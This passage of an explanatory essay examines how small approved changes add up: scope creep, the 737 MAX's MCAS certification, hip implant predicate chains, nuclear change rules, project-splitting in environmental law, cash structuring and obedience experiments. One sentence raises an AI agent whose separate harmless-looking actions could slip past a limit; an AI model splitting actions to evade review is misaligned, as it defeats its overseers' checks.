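The one-sided errors are good evidence against honest mistakes in pricing a fixed design, but weaker evidence against scope creep, because people add to projects much more often than they subtract. Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui, who study construction costs, criticised Flyvbjerg's conclusions in 2018 partly for neglecting changes in scope. They also disputed his choice to measure overruns from the decision to build, when the design may be little more than a sketch. Many construction researchers measure from the signing of the contract and find much smaller overruns. The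 decision to build is the right starting point for judging whether the public was misled, and the contract is the right one for judging how well a contractor ran the job.

Flyvbjerg makes a strong case that if projects of a certain kind nearly always grow in scope, a competent planner should expect this and include the growth in the estimate. He recommends basing the allowance on overruns in similar finished projects, so nobody has to guess what the additions will be. This improves the forecast, but it doesn't make each addition worthwhile, and a generous allowance can tempt people to use it.

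To separate underestimation from added scope in a particular case, an auditor can work out what the originally approved scope would have cost at the prices and quantities that builders actually met. The difference between that figure and the first estimate is underestimation. The rest of the overrun is the cost of added scope, including the disruption it caused. Deciding what counts as an addition is hard, because necessary work that planners left out of a low estimate comes back later as a change order and looks like scope creep. Work should count as an addition only if the project could have done what its sponsors originally promised without it. Dates also help, since growth that appears before any significant change must have another cause.

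Judged this way, most of Sentinel's overrun looks like underestimation, because the missile always needed silos and launch centres and the original estimate priced them far too low. The Virtual Case File's scope did grow after September 2001, but its estimate could hardly have been right anyway, since the FBI had not yet worked out what it was buying. In Berlin the owners clearly added to the building, but it is much harder to say how much of the overrun they caused, because in early 2013 the company still lacked a consistent plan from which to calculate the cost.

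## The Boeing 737 MAX and a hip implant: approval by comparison with an earlier product

Regulators often approve a new product by comparing it with one they accepted earlier. This saves work because a new aircraft or artificial hip may share most of its design with its predecessor, so a regulator with few engineers can concentrate on the differences. But a review of differences is a step test, so small departures can add up, as in biocreep. The review can also miss an unchanged part that has become dangerous because something new depends on it, as happened on the Boeing 737 MAX.

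Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed soon after take-off, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights a sensor gave a false reading, and a new flight-control function called MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) responded by repeatedly pushing the nose down.

### A new aircraft on an old certificate

A type certificate is a regulator's approval of an aircraft design. A manufacturer that changes the design can often apply to amend the old certificate instead of seeking a new one. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, then applies its Changed Product Rule. The rule normally requires the changes and any areas they affect to meet current standards, but allows the rest of the aircraft to meet older ones. Even a changed area can qualify for an exception, for example if meeting a newer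 standard would add little to safety or be impractical.

The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967. The MAX, which received its amended certificate in March 2017, was the 12th model derived from it, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020). Some of the standards the MAX had to meet dated from 1967, some from Boeing's application in 2012, and some from the years between.

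After the crashes, the FAA asked a panel drawn from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to examine how it had certified the flight controls. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) concluded that the FAA and Boeing had followed the Changed Product Rule. The panel thought the rule worked for separate changes but did not adequately address cumulative effects, interactions between systems or the demands on pilots. The rule's designers had wanted reviewers to assume that a change affected the whole aircraft until somebody showed otherwise. Boeing instead submitted each change separately with its own evidence of compliance. The FAA also had no criteria for deciding when an old design could no longer support newer safety standards.

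The faulty readings came from the angle-of-attack sensor, a vane that measures the angle at which the wing meets the air. Boeing had not changed this sensor since the previous generation of the 737, and MCAS did not affect how it worked. The sensor therefore fell outside the "change and areas affected by the change" that reviewers had to examine. But MCAS acted on the sensor's readings, so the same fault now had a new and much worse consequence. The panel recommended that reviewers also look at areas *affecting* a change.

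Boeing also used the MAX's similarity to the older model to argue for keeping older standards. It wanted an exception from newer rules on cockpit alerts partly because differences between the two models might confuse pilots. That concern is reasonable for pilots who already know the older model, but some airlines bought the MAX as their first 737, and the first officer on the Ethiopian flight had gone straight to the MAX.

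### How MCAS outgrew its safety assessment

MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Boeing first designed it for tight turns at high speed, where the MAX might otherwise have failed the handling standards. Boeing mentioned the function to the FAA in 2012 and 2013 but did not emphasise it, according to a timeline by the Transportation Department's inspector general (Insurance Journal, 2020). Boeing's engineers did not regard it as new, partly because a military tanker based on the 767 already had a version. The panel thought the two versions differed enough that Boeing should have pointed MCAS out to the FAA's technical staff.

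During flight tests, the MAX handled unacceptably as it approached a stall at low speed, so Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds as well. This required larger stabiliser movements, because a control surface has to move further at low speed to have the same effect. Dominic Gates of the *Seattle Times* reported in March 2019 that the safety analysis was based on a maximum movement of 0.6 degrees, while the final version of MCAS could move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees, more than four times as far. The stabiliser's physical limit was a little under 5 degrees.

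Boeing had assessed the safety of Revision C of the software requirements, which covered only high speeds. Revision D added low speeds, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E, but the panel found no documented safety analysis of MCAS after Revision C. Boeing had decided that high speed was the critical case and that the addition therefore needed no new assessment. There was some basis for this, because a small movement of the stabiliser has more effect at high speed, but it left the larger movement at low speed without an analysis of its own.

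The analysis also depended on pilots reacting quickly. FAA guidance for test flights, where the pilot knows which fault is coming, commonly allows one second to recognise a malfunction and three to respond. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, or about 1.1 degrees in four seconds, which Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome. A full activation at low speed would last about nine seconds. The panel could find no studies supporting the four-second figure, and a NASA study had found that airline pilots took substantially longer even when they were expecting a problem.

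Boeing had also considered repeated activations, and concluded that several were no worse than one because the crew would bring the aircraft back into trim after each. But if the crew corrected only part of the movement, the next activation began from a worse position. MCAS therefore had a limit on each movement but no effective limit on the total, like the warehouse rule that allowed any number of 4% increases. Two full activations without correction would have taken the stabiliser to its physical limit. Boeing later redesigned MCAS so that it could not operate repeatedly.

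Another gap arose because Boeing considered only the worst case. Its analysis of combined failures already covered the case where one angle-of-attack sensor failed and the other gave false readings, which Boeing rated catastrophic. Since that is the highest rating, Boeing did not update the analysis when it added MCAS. It therefore missed that a single faulty sensor, surely more likely than two simultaneous failures, had become far more dangerous.

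Courthouse News, also drawing on the inspector general's timeline, reports that FAA staff involved in flight tests knew that MCAS had changed, but that certification engineers and the officials who approved pilot training said they did not. Boeing had spread its descriptions of MCAS over several documents, many of them revisions of papers for the previous model. The FAA had at first kept the review of the MCAS safety documents for itself but later delegated it to Boeing's in-house certification unit. That unit had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office overseeing it had 45, including 24 engineers. The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight, urges further reform* quotes the inspector general's later finding that FAA engineers did not fully understand MCAS until after the first crash.

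Investigators disagreed about how much of this to blame on the process. According to AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues*, the inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed established procedures, but that FAA guidance dealt poorly with adding new technology to existing models. The House committee's majority staff were harsher. In their final report, quoted in *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), they blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency among its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". Both accounts can be right, because a procedure that relies on the applicant to point out what matters will work badly if the applicant does not. A whole-aircraft review would also have depended on Boeing's information, but reviewers who had to trace what MCAS relied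 on would have had more reason to ask about the sensor.

### Whole-aircraft review and the reform since 2020

The panel recommended that regulators evaluate how every change affects the whole aircraft, including its crew, with effort proportional to the change's impact. It also recommended mandatory reviews of the whole aircraft during certification, because a process made up of many small details leaves little opportunity to consider the aircraft as a whole.

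In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which required the FAA to revise the Changed Product Rule with other countries' regulators. Congress also asked whether certificates should have an age limit after which nobody could amend them. According to the FAA's *Changed Product Rule Recommendations* (2022), the research organisation MITRE weighed the costs and benefits of a limit and advised against one, and the regulators agreed.

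They proposed a cumulative test instead. To decide whether a changed aircraft needs a new certificate, reviewers would compare it with a "reference type design", normally the design that first received the certificate. This differs from the "baseline product", the aviation term for the model that the manufacturer now wants to change. A manufacturer could adopt a later reference design only by showing that the whole aircraft met every current standard, with no exceptions.

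The Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee (2024), whose members came mainly from industry, generally opposed a reference design separate from the current product. In case regulators required one anyway, it proposed letting manufacturers reset the reference while still using some older standards, provided the design met the safety objectives of the newer ones. The committee argued that these easier terms would encourage more frequent full reviews. They may, but they would also give regulators and manufacturers another point to negotiate, and the panel had already found the existing terms too vague.

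The committee did accept a form of running total for the separate question of whether a change is "significant" enough to require compliance with current standards. In its example, a manufacturer increases an aircraft's maximum weight by 9%, then updates the cockpit displays, then adds another 10% to the weight. If the FAA has not updated the relevant standards in between, reviewers would assess the two weight changes together as a 19% increase.

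The committee also proposed that a large airliner should need a new certificate if it met at least three of five criteria: a different main configuration, a large change in dimensions (such as a fuselage more than 40% longer), extensive accumulated changes to critical systems, a different form of propulsion, or a change of more than 45% in thrust or weight. The MAX 8 can take off at roughly 65% more weight than the first 737, which meets the last criterion. Its fuselage is just under 40% longer, and it still has two jet engines under its wings, so the result would probably depend on its systems. Adding MCAS, a small software change, would hardly have affected the count. The committee's proposed methods for tracing which areas a change affects are more relevant to the danger from MCAS.

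The committee was still making recommendations in July 2026, more than five years after the law. Its *Addendum to Final Report* (2026) recommends that the FAA define the main terms more clearly and publish a method for finding affected areas and rechecking them as a design develops. It also recommends keeping the requirement to consider earlier changes when deciding whether a new one is significant, but no longer letting later revisions of the safety standards influence that decision.

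### The ancestors of a hip implant

Chains of comparison can be much longer for medical devices in the United States. Since 1976, manufacturers have been able to bring most medium-risk devices to market through the 510(k) route, by showing the FDA that a new device is "substantially equivalent" to a legally marketed one, known as the predicate. The two must have the same intended use. Their technology may differ if the difference raises no new kinds of questions about safety and effectiveness and the evidence shows that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. Manufacturers usually do this without a clinical trial. Once the FDA clears a device, it can become the predicate for another.

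The ASR XL, a metal-on-metal artificial hip, reached American patients this way in 2005. Its maker, DePuy, had combined a shallow metal cup from a different kind of hip operation with a large metal head and a conventional stem. The cup and head could wear against each other and release cobalt and chromium particles, which damaged the surrounding tissue. DePuy recalled the ASR hips in August 2010, after about 93,000 operations worldwide. British registry data suggested that about 13% of patients with the ASR XL needed another operation within five years.

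Brent Ardaugh, Stephen Graves and Rita Redberg traced the implant's predicates in "The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant" (2013). They found 95 devices going back more than five decades, including early metal-on-metal hips that surgeons had largely abandoned in favour of a design with a plastic cup. The law bars manufacturers from using a predicate that the FDA or a court has removed from the market, but not necessarily one that a company stopped selling because it performed badly.

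A cumulative test, which compares each new hip with the first in its line, would not show that the new hip is safe. The oldest devices in these chains were on sale before 1976, and the FDA had never assessed their safety, whereas the 737 line began with a full certification. A new hip could pass the test by closely matching a poor early device, so reviewers need direct evidence about the new hip itself. In 2016 the FDA began to require this evidence for metal-on-metal total hips by making manufacturers apply for full approval.

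The 510(k) route is defensible for simpler products. The FDA clears roughly 3,000 devices a year, and requiring trials for every slightly altered thermometer or surgical clamp would be wasteful. The agency also partly guards against small changes adding up within a single product. A company can make minor changes without a new submission, but FDA guidance tells it to compare each altered version with the one the agency last cleared, not with the previous version. Each comparison therefore covers all the changes since the last clearance, but a new clearance resets the baseline.

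### Four ways to keep the whole in view

A configuration baseline is an approved set of documents that describes a product at a particular point. Engineers number each later change, record who approved it, and check at intervals that the product still matches its documents. If the baseline includes the safety assessment, an auditor can see, for example, that the assessment covers Revision C while the aircraft carries Revision E. This practice is inexpensive and would have exposed one of the plainest failures in the MAX's certification, but it doesn't show whether the accumulated changes are acceptable.

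A federal regulation, 10 CFR 50.59, sets out which changes the operator of an American nuclear plant may approve itself. The operator must ask the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for a licence amendment if a change would, among other things, more than minimally increase the likelihood or consequences of an accident, make a new type of accident possible, or alter the design limits for the barriers that contain radioactive material. For other changes, the operator keeps a written evaluation and sends the Commission a summary at least every two years.

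The test compares a change with the plant's safety report as updated, so it is in part a step test. The industry's guidance, which the Commission endorsed, reduces the problem when the consequence is a radiation dose. A change may use up no more than 10% of the gap between the current calculated dose and the regulatory limit. Ten changes that each used the full 10% would use about 65% of the original gap (1 − 0.9^10), but the allowance shrinks each time, so the total can never pass the limit. The guidance also sets lower fixed ceilings for particular accidents.

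The operator still has to judge its own changes correctly. In 2010 and 2011, Southern California Edison installed new steam generators at its San Onofre plant and concluded that the replacement itself needed no licence amendment. Each new generator had 377 more tubes than the old one and different supports. In January 2012 a tube leaked, and inspectors found that tubes had been rubbing against one another. The company closed the plant permanently in 2013. Critics argued that regulators should have reviewed the replacement as a new design, though a licensing review might not have caught the vibration that made the tubes rub.

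Many other countries also review the entire plant again about every ten years. Under the International Atomic Energy Agency's 2013 guidance, these reviews should cover the cumulative effects of ageing and modifications, along with new knowledge and operating experience. Specialists examine 14 subjects, including the plant's design, equipment and procedures, and then assess the findings together. They compare the plant with current standards as well as with its own licence. For instance, French regulators required improvements to bring the country's 32 oldest reactors closer to the safety of a new design before allowing them to run beyond 40 years.

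A ten-year review interval suits slow changes such as corrosion, but it would have been too late for MCAS, which led to fatal crashes within two years of the MAX entering service. The reviews the panel recommended during an aircraft's design would have had a better chance of catching the problem, especially if a major change in a function's authority triggered one automatically.

The FDA can approve some future changes to medical devices that use AI in advance. A December 2022 law lets manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan, and the agency issued final guidance on these plans for AI in December 2024. The plan lists the intended changes, explains how the company will develop and test them, and assesses their risks. For example, a company whose software detects strokes in brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from additional scanners. The company would commit to releasing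 the new version only if it still detects a stated share of strokes in a fixed set of test images. Changes outside the plan may need a new submission.

In its guidance, the FDA asks the manufacturer to compare the modified device with the version that has none of the changes, and to describe the combined effect of all the changes. Under the 2022 law, only the version the FDA reviewed, before any changes under the plan, can serve as a predicate. Without that condition, a competitor could use software that had already changed several times as its starting point, and a long chain of comparisons like the hip implant's could form much faster. The plan still depends on the quality of its tests. A fixed set of test images can become unrepresentative as hospitals and patients change, so the manufacturer also has to monitor how the device performs in use.

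### Would stricter approval discourage improvements?

The aviation committee objected to stricter rules mainly because they could keep old products in service without improvements. A more powerful engine, for example, can help a small aircraft climb over obstacles. If installing it meant certifying the whole aircraft again, the owner might keep the weaker engine. There is some evidence for this effect outside aviation. American clean-air law lets older factories avoid certain requirements until they make a major modification. In a 2004 study of plants in New York State, John List and colleagues found that this rule had discouraged modifications and done little to hasten closures.

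This is a strong argument against requiring full approval for every change, or after a fixed number of years. It is weaker against a whole-system assessment whose depth depends on what the change could affect. Changing a function that can move the stabiliser needs more scrutiny than changing a cabin light, but neither requires reassessing every seat and door. Predetermined plans can also lower the cost of useful changes, because the manufacturer knows beforehand what evidence it will need.

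The committee proposed that some changes not require a new certificate, including those that correct an unsafe condition and any others the FAA finds acceptable. The proposal would also let aircraft already past the thresholds grow by up to another 10% in measures such as weight and thrust. Some relief for safety fixes makes sense, but the FAA should still examine how each fix interacts with the rest of the aircraft, since Boeing added MCAS itself so that the MAX would meet the standards for safe handling.

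## Splitting one project or payment to stay below a limit

Anyone who knows the limit on a single change can split a larger change into parts that stay below it. Salami-slicing means deliberately dividing one action in this way so that each part escapes the review or resistance that the whole would meet. Lawmakers have dealt with it for decades, especially in environmental law and banking, and have tried several ways of counting the parts together.

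### Schelling's child at the water's edge

In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling illustrates salami tactics with a child whose parents have told him to stay out of the water. The child sits on the bank with his feet in. When nobody objects, he stands up, which puts no more of him in the water than before. Then he wades about at the same depth, then slightly deeper, and soon his parents are shouting at him not to swim out of sight. *Salami Tactics* (2021) traces the name at least to the late 1940s, when the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi said he had got his rivals to cut off ever-larger parts of their own party like slices of salami.

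Schelling was writing about states that test one another's promises to fight. No government goes to war because a few drunken soldiers wander over a border. A rival can therefore start with an intrusion too small to justify fighting, call it an accident if anyone resists, and treat it as a precedent if no one does.

Suppose a territory is worth 100 to its defender, a fight would do the defender 30 worth of damage, and a rival takes the territory in ten slices worth 10 each. A defender who judges each slice separately gives way every time, because 10 is less than 30, and loses everything. If one fight would end the slicing for good, the defender does better by fighting at the start. But after seven slices only 30 is left to save, so even a defender who now sees the whole pattern gains nothing by fighting.

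The tactic sometimes fails. Schelling thought the Soviet Union had misjudged how much the United States would tolerate in Cuba. He also suggested that a country that cannot define its commitments exactly may benefit from a reputation for occasionally overreacting. Such a reputation may deter a hostile state, but it suits a legal system poorly, because people ought to be able to find out in advance what the authorities will do. Lawmakers have mostly preferred to add the parts together and apply the limit to the total.

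### Forests, bogs and a ring road in European law

A 1985 European directive required national authorities to assess any project likely to have significant effects on the environment before approving it. For many kinds of project, governments could set size thresholds for assessment. Ireland chose 70 hectares for new forests, 100 for land reclamation and 50 for peat extraction. In *Commission of the European Communities v Ireland* (1999), the European Court of Justice ruled that these thresholds broke the directive because Ireland had ignored the nature and location of projects and had not stopped developers from evading assessment by splitting them.

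Ireland already had a cumulative test for forests. Officials counted any adjacent land the same applicant had planted in the previous three years toward the limit. But different developers could plant side by side, each within the limit. Under the size rule alone, thirty developers planting just under 70 hectares each could have covered Pettigo Plateau, an intact bog of about 2,097 hectares.

In the Burren, a limestone landscape in County Clare, a survey found 59 recent reclamation sites totalling 256 hectares. They averaged about 4 hectares, far below the 100-hectare threshold for assessment, so nobody assessed any of them. Yet bulldozers had levelled limestone pavement, and ancient remains had disappeared. Nothing suggests that the farmers coordinated. Ireland replied that the sites made up less than 1% of the Burren, but the judges concluded that the works, taken together, were likely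 to have significant effects.

Ireland also argued that nobody had proved abuse of the thresholds. The European Court of Justice held that proof of abuse was unnecessary, because the fault was in the wording of Ireland's law and the directive aimed to prevent damage, not to repair it. This seems right, because projects that are successfully split are never assessed and so leave little evidence.

Some projects simply outgrow the limit. Peat extraction at Clonfinane Bog began in 1994 on less than 50 hectares, but it covered more than that by 1996, when someone first asked about an assessment. In 2008 the Court ruled against Ireland again, in a case about a wind farm at Derrybrien, County Galway, where construction had set off a large peat landslide. According to Agence Europe's *Ireland found guilty of failing to fully transcribe environmental impact assessments directive* (2008), the Court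 ruled that an assessment made after work had begun could not be used to approve a project retrospectively. It also required authorities to treat any work related to a project as part of it, so at Derrybrien they had to consider the roads and the digging of peat as well as the turbines.

A few weeks later the Court considered Madrid's rebuilding of its M-30 ring road, which the city had divided into separate projects. It repeated that splitting a project could not be a way to get around the directive, and left the Spanish court to decide whether the parts should count as one project, based on how close together they were, how similar they were and how they interacted. These criteria are sensible but leave the judge a good deal of discretion.

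### Segmentation and cumulative effects in the United States

The National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions before deciding on them. An agency may still approve a harmful project once it has properly studied the harm, even if the study adds up all the effects.

Kranz and Perls (2025), in *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County*, distinguish segmentation from cumulative effects. Segmentation means dividing one project into smaller ones to make its effects look smaller, and courts have treated it as unlawful. To guard against it, federal highway rules require a road section to have sensible end points and to be useful even if nobody builds the next section. Cumulative effects are a project's effects combined with those of other past, present and reasonably foreseeable actions. A road section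 can meet the highway rules on segmentation and still add to the damage that earlier roads have done to the same forest.

The duty to consider cumulative effects came largely from regulations issued by the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House body. The regulations imposed this duty from 1978 to 2020 and again from 2022. According to Venable's *CEQ Formally Rescinds Its NEPA Implementing Regulations* (2026), a federal appeals court held in 2024 that the Council had no authority to issue binding rules, and President Trump ordered it to rescind the regulations in January 2025. The Council removed them in an interim rule that took effect in April 2025 and confirmed the removal in *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026). The National Environmental Policy Act remains in force, and each agency now works mainly from its own procedures. The Council's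 guidance of February 2025 told agencies to avoid the concept of "cumulative" effects when they revised those procedures.

In May 2025 the Supreme Court narrowed the required review further in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. The Surface Transportation Board, which regulates railways, had approved an 88-mile line to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin towards refineries on the Gulf Coast. An appeals court rejected the Board's environmental study for not analysing the extra drilling and refining, even though the line's undisputed purpose was to increase oil production. The Supreme Court reversed the appeals court 8–0.

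Justice Kavanaugh's majority opinion starts from the text of the Act, which concerns the "proposed action". He reasoned that the drilling and refining were separate projects, outside the Board's authority and subject to review by other agencies, and that judges should therefore defer to an agency's reasonable choice of where a study ends. He also complained that opponents had used the Act to delay construction, and thought it unfair to make the review of a modest railway cover everything from the wells to the refineries. The Cato Institute's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* welcomes the ruling on similar grounds, arguing that some lower courts had turned a procedural duty into a means of blocking infrastructure. Three justices agreed with the result on the narrower ground that the Board could not lawfully have refused the line over the harm its freight might do. This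 seems the best argument for the outcome, since studying an effect is of little use when it cannot change the decision.

Critics object mainly to the Court's view of causation. Legal Planet's *A Critical Analysis of the Seven County Opinion* (2025) compares the railway to a gate and says that someone who unlatches it and lets a bull into a crowded fairground is responsible for the injuries, however small the act. The Regulatory Review's *A Missed Opportunity to Clarify NEPA Law* (2025) argues that if the Board had refused the railway, owners of oil rights could have sued, and the Court would readily have traced their losses to the refusal. Kranz and Perls doubt that other agencies will cover what the Board left out, because most federal environmental laws deal with one source and one pollutant at a time. They also cite research that attributes serious delays more to short-staffed agencies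 and overlapping standards than to environmental review.

The railway was a poor example of salami-slicing, because nobody had split a single project to hide its size and the Board prepared a full study of the line. The ruling matters more for later cases where an agency that wants a project approved also decides what counts as part of it. The Court allowed that interrelated projects close in time and place may be a single project. In Legal Planet's view, it had to, because agencies could otherwise divide projects freely. But it is hard to tell how far this exception goes, because the Court's example was a ski resort whose environmental study covered later housing on private land, outside the federal agency's control.

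### Cash deposits just under $10,000

American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the Treasury. If a bank knows that one person has made several deposits on the same business day, it must add them together, even if he used different branches.

Suppose a man sells a boat for $36,000 in cash. If he deposits $9,000 at each of four branches on Monday, the bank reports the total. If he instead deposits $9,000 a day from Monday to Thursday, no day's total passes the limit, because the count restarts each day.

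In 1986 Congress dealt with this by making it a separate offence, called structuring, to break up transactions in order to evade the report. The boat seller commits this offence if he spreads out his deposits to avoid the report, even though he came by the money honestly, but not if he does it because he dislikes carrying a lot of cash.

How much a defendant must know to be convicted of structuring has been controversial. In 1988 a gambler named Waldemar Ratzlaf went to a Nevada casino with $100,000 in cash to pay towards a debt. The casino told him that it would have to report a large cash payment, then lent him a limousine and an employee to take him round the local banks, where he bought cashier's cheques for just under $10,000 each. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction in 1994, by five votes to four, because prosecutors had not proved he knew that structuring was illegal. Congress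 removed that requirement the same year, so prosecutors now need to show only that a defendant knew about the reporting requirement and meant to avoid it.

US law prohibits structuring, which means splitting cash transactions to avoid the reports banks must file on those over $10,000. The law has been enforced against people who were hiding nothing else. In 2013 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) seized nearly $33,000 from Carole Hinders, who ran a cash-only restaurant in Iowa. She said her mother had advised her to keep deposits small to save the bank paperwork. The government later dropped the case. A Treasury inspector general reported in 2017 that the money came from lawful sources in roughly nine out of ten structuring seizures it sampled. Since 2019 the IRS has been allowed to seize money for structuring only if the money came from an illegal source or the owner was concealing another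 crime.

Banks must also report patterns that look suspicious, generally those involving $5,000 or more, and must not tell the customer. Since customers cannot be sure what will look suspicious, this rule works a little like the unpredictability Schelling recommended.

### Deciding what counts as one

Adding up projects or payments over a fixed period is the easiest of these methods to apply, but also the easiest to evade by waiting. An Irish landowner could plant 69 hectares, wait a little over three years and plant another 69 next door. A longer period catches more of these cases but also groups projects or payments that are largely unrelated. For example, a bank that added up a month's deposits would report many ordinary shops.

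Adding up changes by common purpose works even when they are spread out over time, but the result depends on how broadly someone describes the purpose. In Utah, the project included only the railway if its purpose was to lay 88 miles of track, but it also included the wells and refineries if its purpose was to sell more oil. Both descriptions are true. An applicant will usually prefer the narrow one and an opponent the broad one, so it matters a great deal whether the agency or a judge has the final say.

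Neither method would have caught the farmers in the Burren, who were separate people improving their own land. Counting cumulative effects on a place would have, because it includes effects no matter who caused them. But someone then has to decide where the place begins and ends, and Ireland could call 256 hectares insignificant by comparing them with the whole Burren. This method can also put the whole burden on the latest and smallest applicant, as with the warehouse manager's fifth request. Ireland warned that the cost of assessments would stop families from cutting turf for their own use. The Court answered that a government could set several thresholds, with lower ones for fragile sites and higher ones elsewhere.

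Penalizing intent avoids much of this line-drawing, because the splitter's plan connects the parts. Banks can keep a simple one-day count while prosecutors deal with people who exploit it. But intent is hard to prove, and the Hinders case showed that people can intend to stay below a limit without doing anything worth punishing. Penalizing intent also doesn't help where nobody meant to split anything, as in the Burren, or perhaps with an AI agent whose separate actions all look harmless.

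The Commission told the Court that intensive sheep grazing was seriously degrading 60,000 hectares in the west of Ireland. Ireland argued that it would be absurd to make farmers ask permission whenever they wanted more sheep. The Court accepted that sheep farming had grown without restraint and might harm the environment, but it rejected this part of the complaint because the Commission had not shown that sheep farming was a "project".

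## Experiments on people who decide in sequence

Unlike someone who splits a payment to hide its total, most of the engineers, officials and regulators in the earlier cases weren't hiding a total from anybody, and the records often don't make clear why they kept approving changes. Psychologists can test possible reasons by randomly assigning people to different sequences of decisions. Three distinct possibilities are that people want to stay consistent with what they have already agreed to, that they fail to notice how far things have moved, and that they are defending an earlier choice of their own.

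### A small request before a large one

In 1966 Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser published the experiments behind the "foot-in-the-door" technique, in which agreeing to a small request makes people more likely to agree to a large one. A caller rang housewives in Palo Alto, California, and asked a few questions about household soaps. Three days later he asked whether five or six men could spend two hours going through the house, cupboards included, to list every product in it. Of the 36 women who had answered the questions, 53% agreed, compared with 22% of the 36 who had received no earlier call. Among women who had agreed to answer questions but were never asked any, 33% agreed to the visit.

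In a second experiment, Freedman and Fraser asked homeowners to put a large, badly lettered "Drive Carefully" sign in the front yard. About 17% agreed when this was the first request, compared with 76% of those who had accepted a three-inch sign about safe driving two weeks earlier. Even among people who had instead signed a petition to keep California beautiful, almost half agreed. The second request came from a different person, so people were not just obliging somebody they had already helped. The researchers suggested that agreeing once changes how people see themselves, and that they then act in line with that view.

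Later researchers have mostly found much smaller effects. In 1983 Arthur Beaman and colleagues combined results from more than 120 experimental groups and called the effect small at best. Nearly half of the studies that followed the basic procedure had found no effect or the opposite one. The Polish psychologist Dariusz Dolinski writes, however, that experiments on the self-image explanation generally reproduced the original result. *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* reports a less encouraging direct replication. In 2003 the small request worked in Ukraine but not in Poland, and in 2013 it made no significant difference in either country.

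So a wish for consistency probably makes some people slightly more willing to approve a second step. Even a small effect could matter if it recurred at every step of a long series. But these experiments had only two steps, and the participants were deciding whether to do a favour, not whether a change was safe.

Starting with a large request can also make people more likely to agree to a smaller one. In 1975 Robert Cialdini and colleagues asked students to spend two hours a week for two years counselling young offenders. Everyone refused, and the researchers then asked them to take a group of young offenders to the zoo for an afternoon. Half agreed, compared with 17% of students who heard only the second request. German researchers replicated the result in 2021. Similarly, in the White House in 1965, sending two battalions looked modest beside the three divisions that Johnson had turned down.

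### Milgram's thirty switches

Stanley Milgram's 1963 paper "Behavioral Study of Obedience" describes a much longer series. Forty men from around New Haven believed they were helping with a memory study at Yale. For every wrong answer, each man had to give a "learner" in the next room an electric shock, moving one switch higher each time. The 30 switches ran from 15 to 450 volts in steps of 15. The learner was an accomplice who received no shocks. If a participant hesitated, the experimenter told him to go on. Of the 40 men, 26 continued to the last switch. Milgram had earlier described the procedure to 14 Yale students, who predicted on average that about 1% of people would go that far.

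Milgram focused on obedience to authority. In a 1981 article, the psychologist Steven Gilbert argued that the gradual increase in the shocks deserved more weight in explaining why participants continued. A man who has just given a 195-volt shock has no obvious reason to refuse to give one of 210, and refusing would suggest that he should have stopped earlier. The participants were in effect applying a step test with a limit of 15 volts, judging each shock by how much it exceeded the last.

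The points at which people stopped partly support Gilbert. In the 1963 version, the learner first protested at the 300-volt shock, by pounding on the wall. Nobody had stopped before then. Five men refused to go on at that point, and the other nine who refused did so within the next five switches. In other versions the learner complained earlier, and at 150 volts he demanded to be let out. Dominic Packer's 2008 reanalysis of eight of Milgram's experiments found that refusals were most common at that point. People seem to have needed an event that made the next switch different from the last one. An approver reviewing small changes may never get such an event unless somebody has decided in advance when she must stop and consider all the changes together.

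Milgram published no version of his experiment in which he asked people to begin at 450 volts, so nobody can say how much of the obedience came from the small steps. Ethical rules have since made the full experiment almost impossible to repeat.

In a partial replication of Milgram's study published in 2009, Jerry Burger ended each session once the participant had shown whether he or she would go beyond 150 volts. In the comparable version of Milgram's study, 33 of 40 men had passed that point, and 26 of them had gone on to the end, at 450 volts. Burger found that 28 of 40 people were ready to continue past 150 volts, which is not significantly fewer. In 2017 Dolinski and colleagues reported that 72 of 80 Polish participants pressed all ten switches in a similarly shortened version. Both results suggest that people still obey in the early part of the series, but neither study tested how many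 would reach 450 volts.

There are several other explanations, any of which could be true along with Gilbert's. Milgram thought that people handed over responsibility to the experimenter and stopped judging for themselves. Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher argue that participants continued because they believed in the scientific purpose. They point out that the bluntest instruction, which told participants they had no choice, worked worst. In Burger's study, everyone who heard it refused. Gina Perry and colleagues, using Milgram's own records, found in 2020 that participants who believed the shocks were real were more likely to stop.

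Other people's behavior also mattered. In one version of Milgram's experiment, only 4 of 40 participants went to the end after two fellow "teachers" quit. But when Burger had some participants watch one person refuse, 19 of 30 continued anyway.

### Escalation of commitment

Barry Staw's "Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy" (1976) is about people who know that something has gone badly. Staw asked 240 business students to play a company's finance officer. Half chose which of two divisions would get $10 million for research, and the other half were told that a previous officer had chosen. Each student then read that the funded division had done either well or badly over the next five years, and divided another $20 million between the two divisions.

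Students who had picked the division themselves and seen it do badly gave it about $13 million on average. The other three groups gave the funded division between about $8 million and $9.5 million. A struggling division may need more money, but the students who had inherited the failing division had the same figures and gave it much less.

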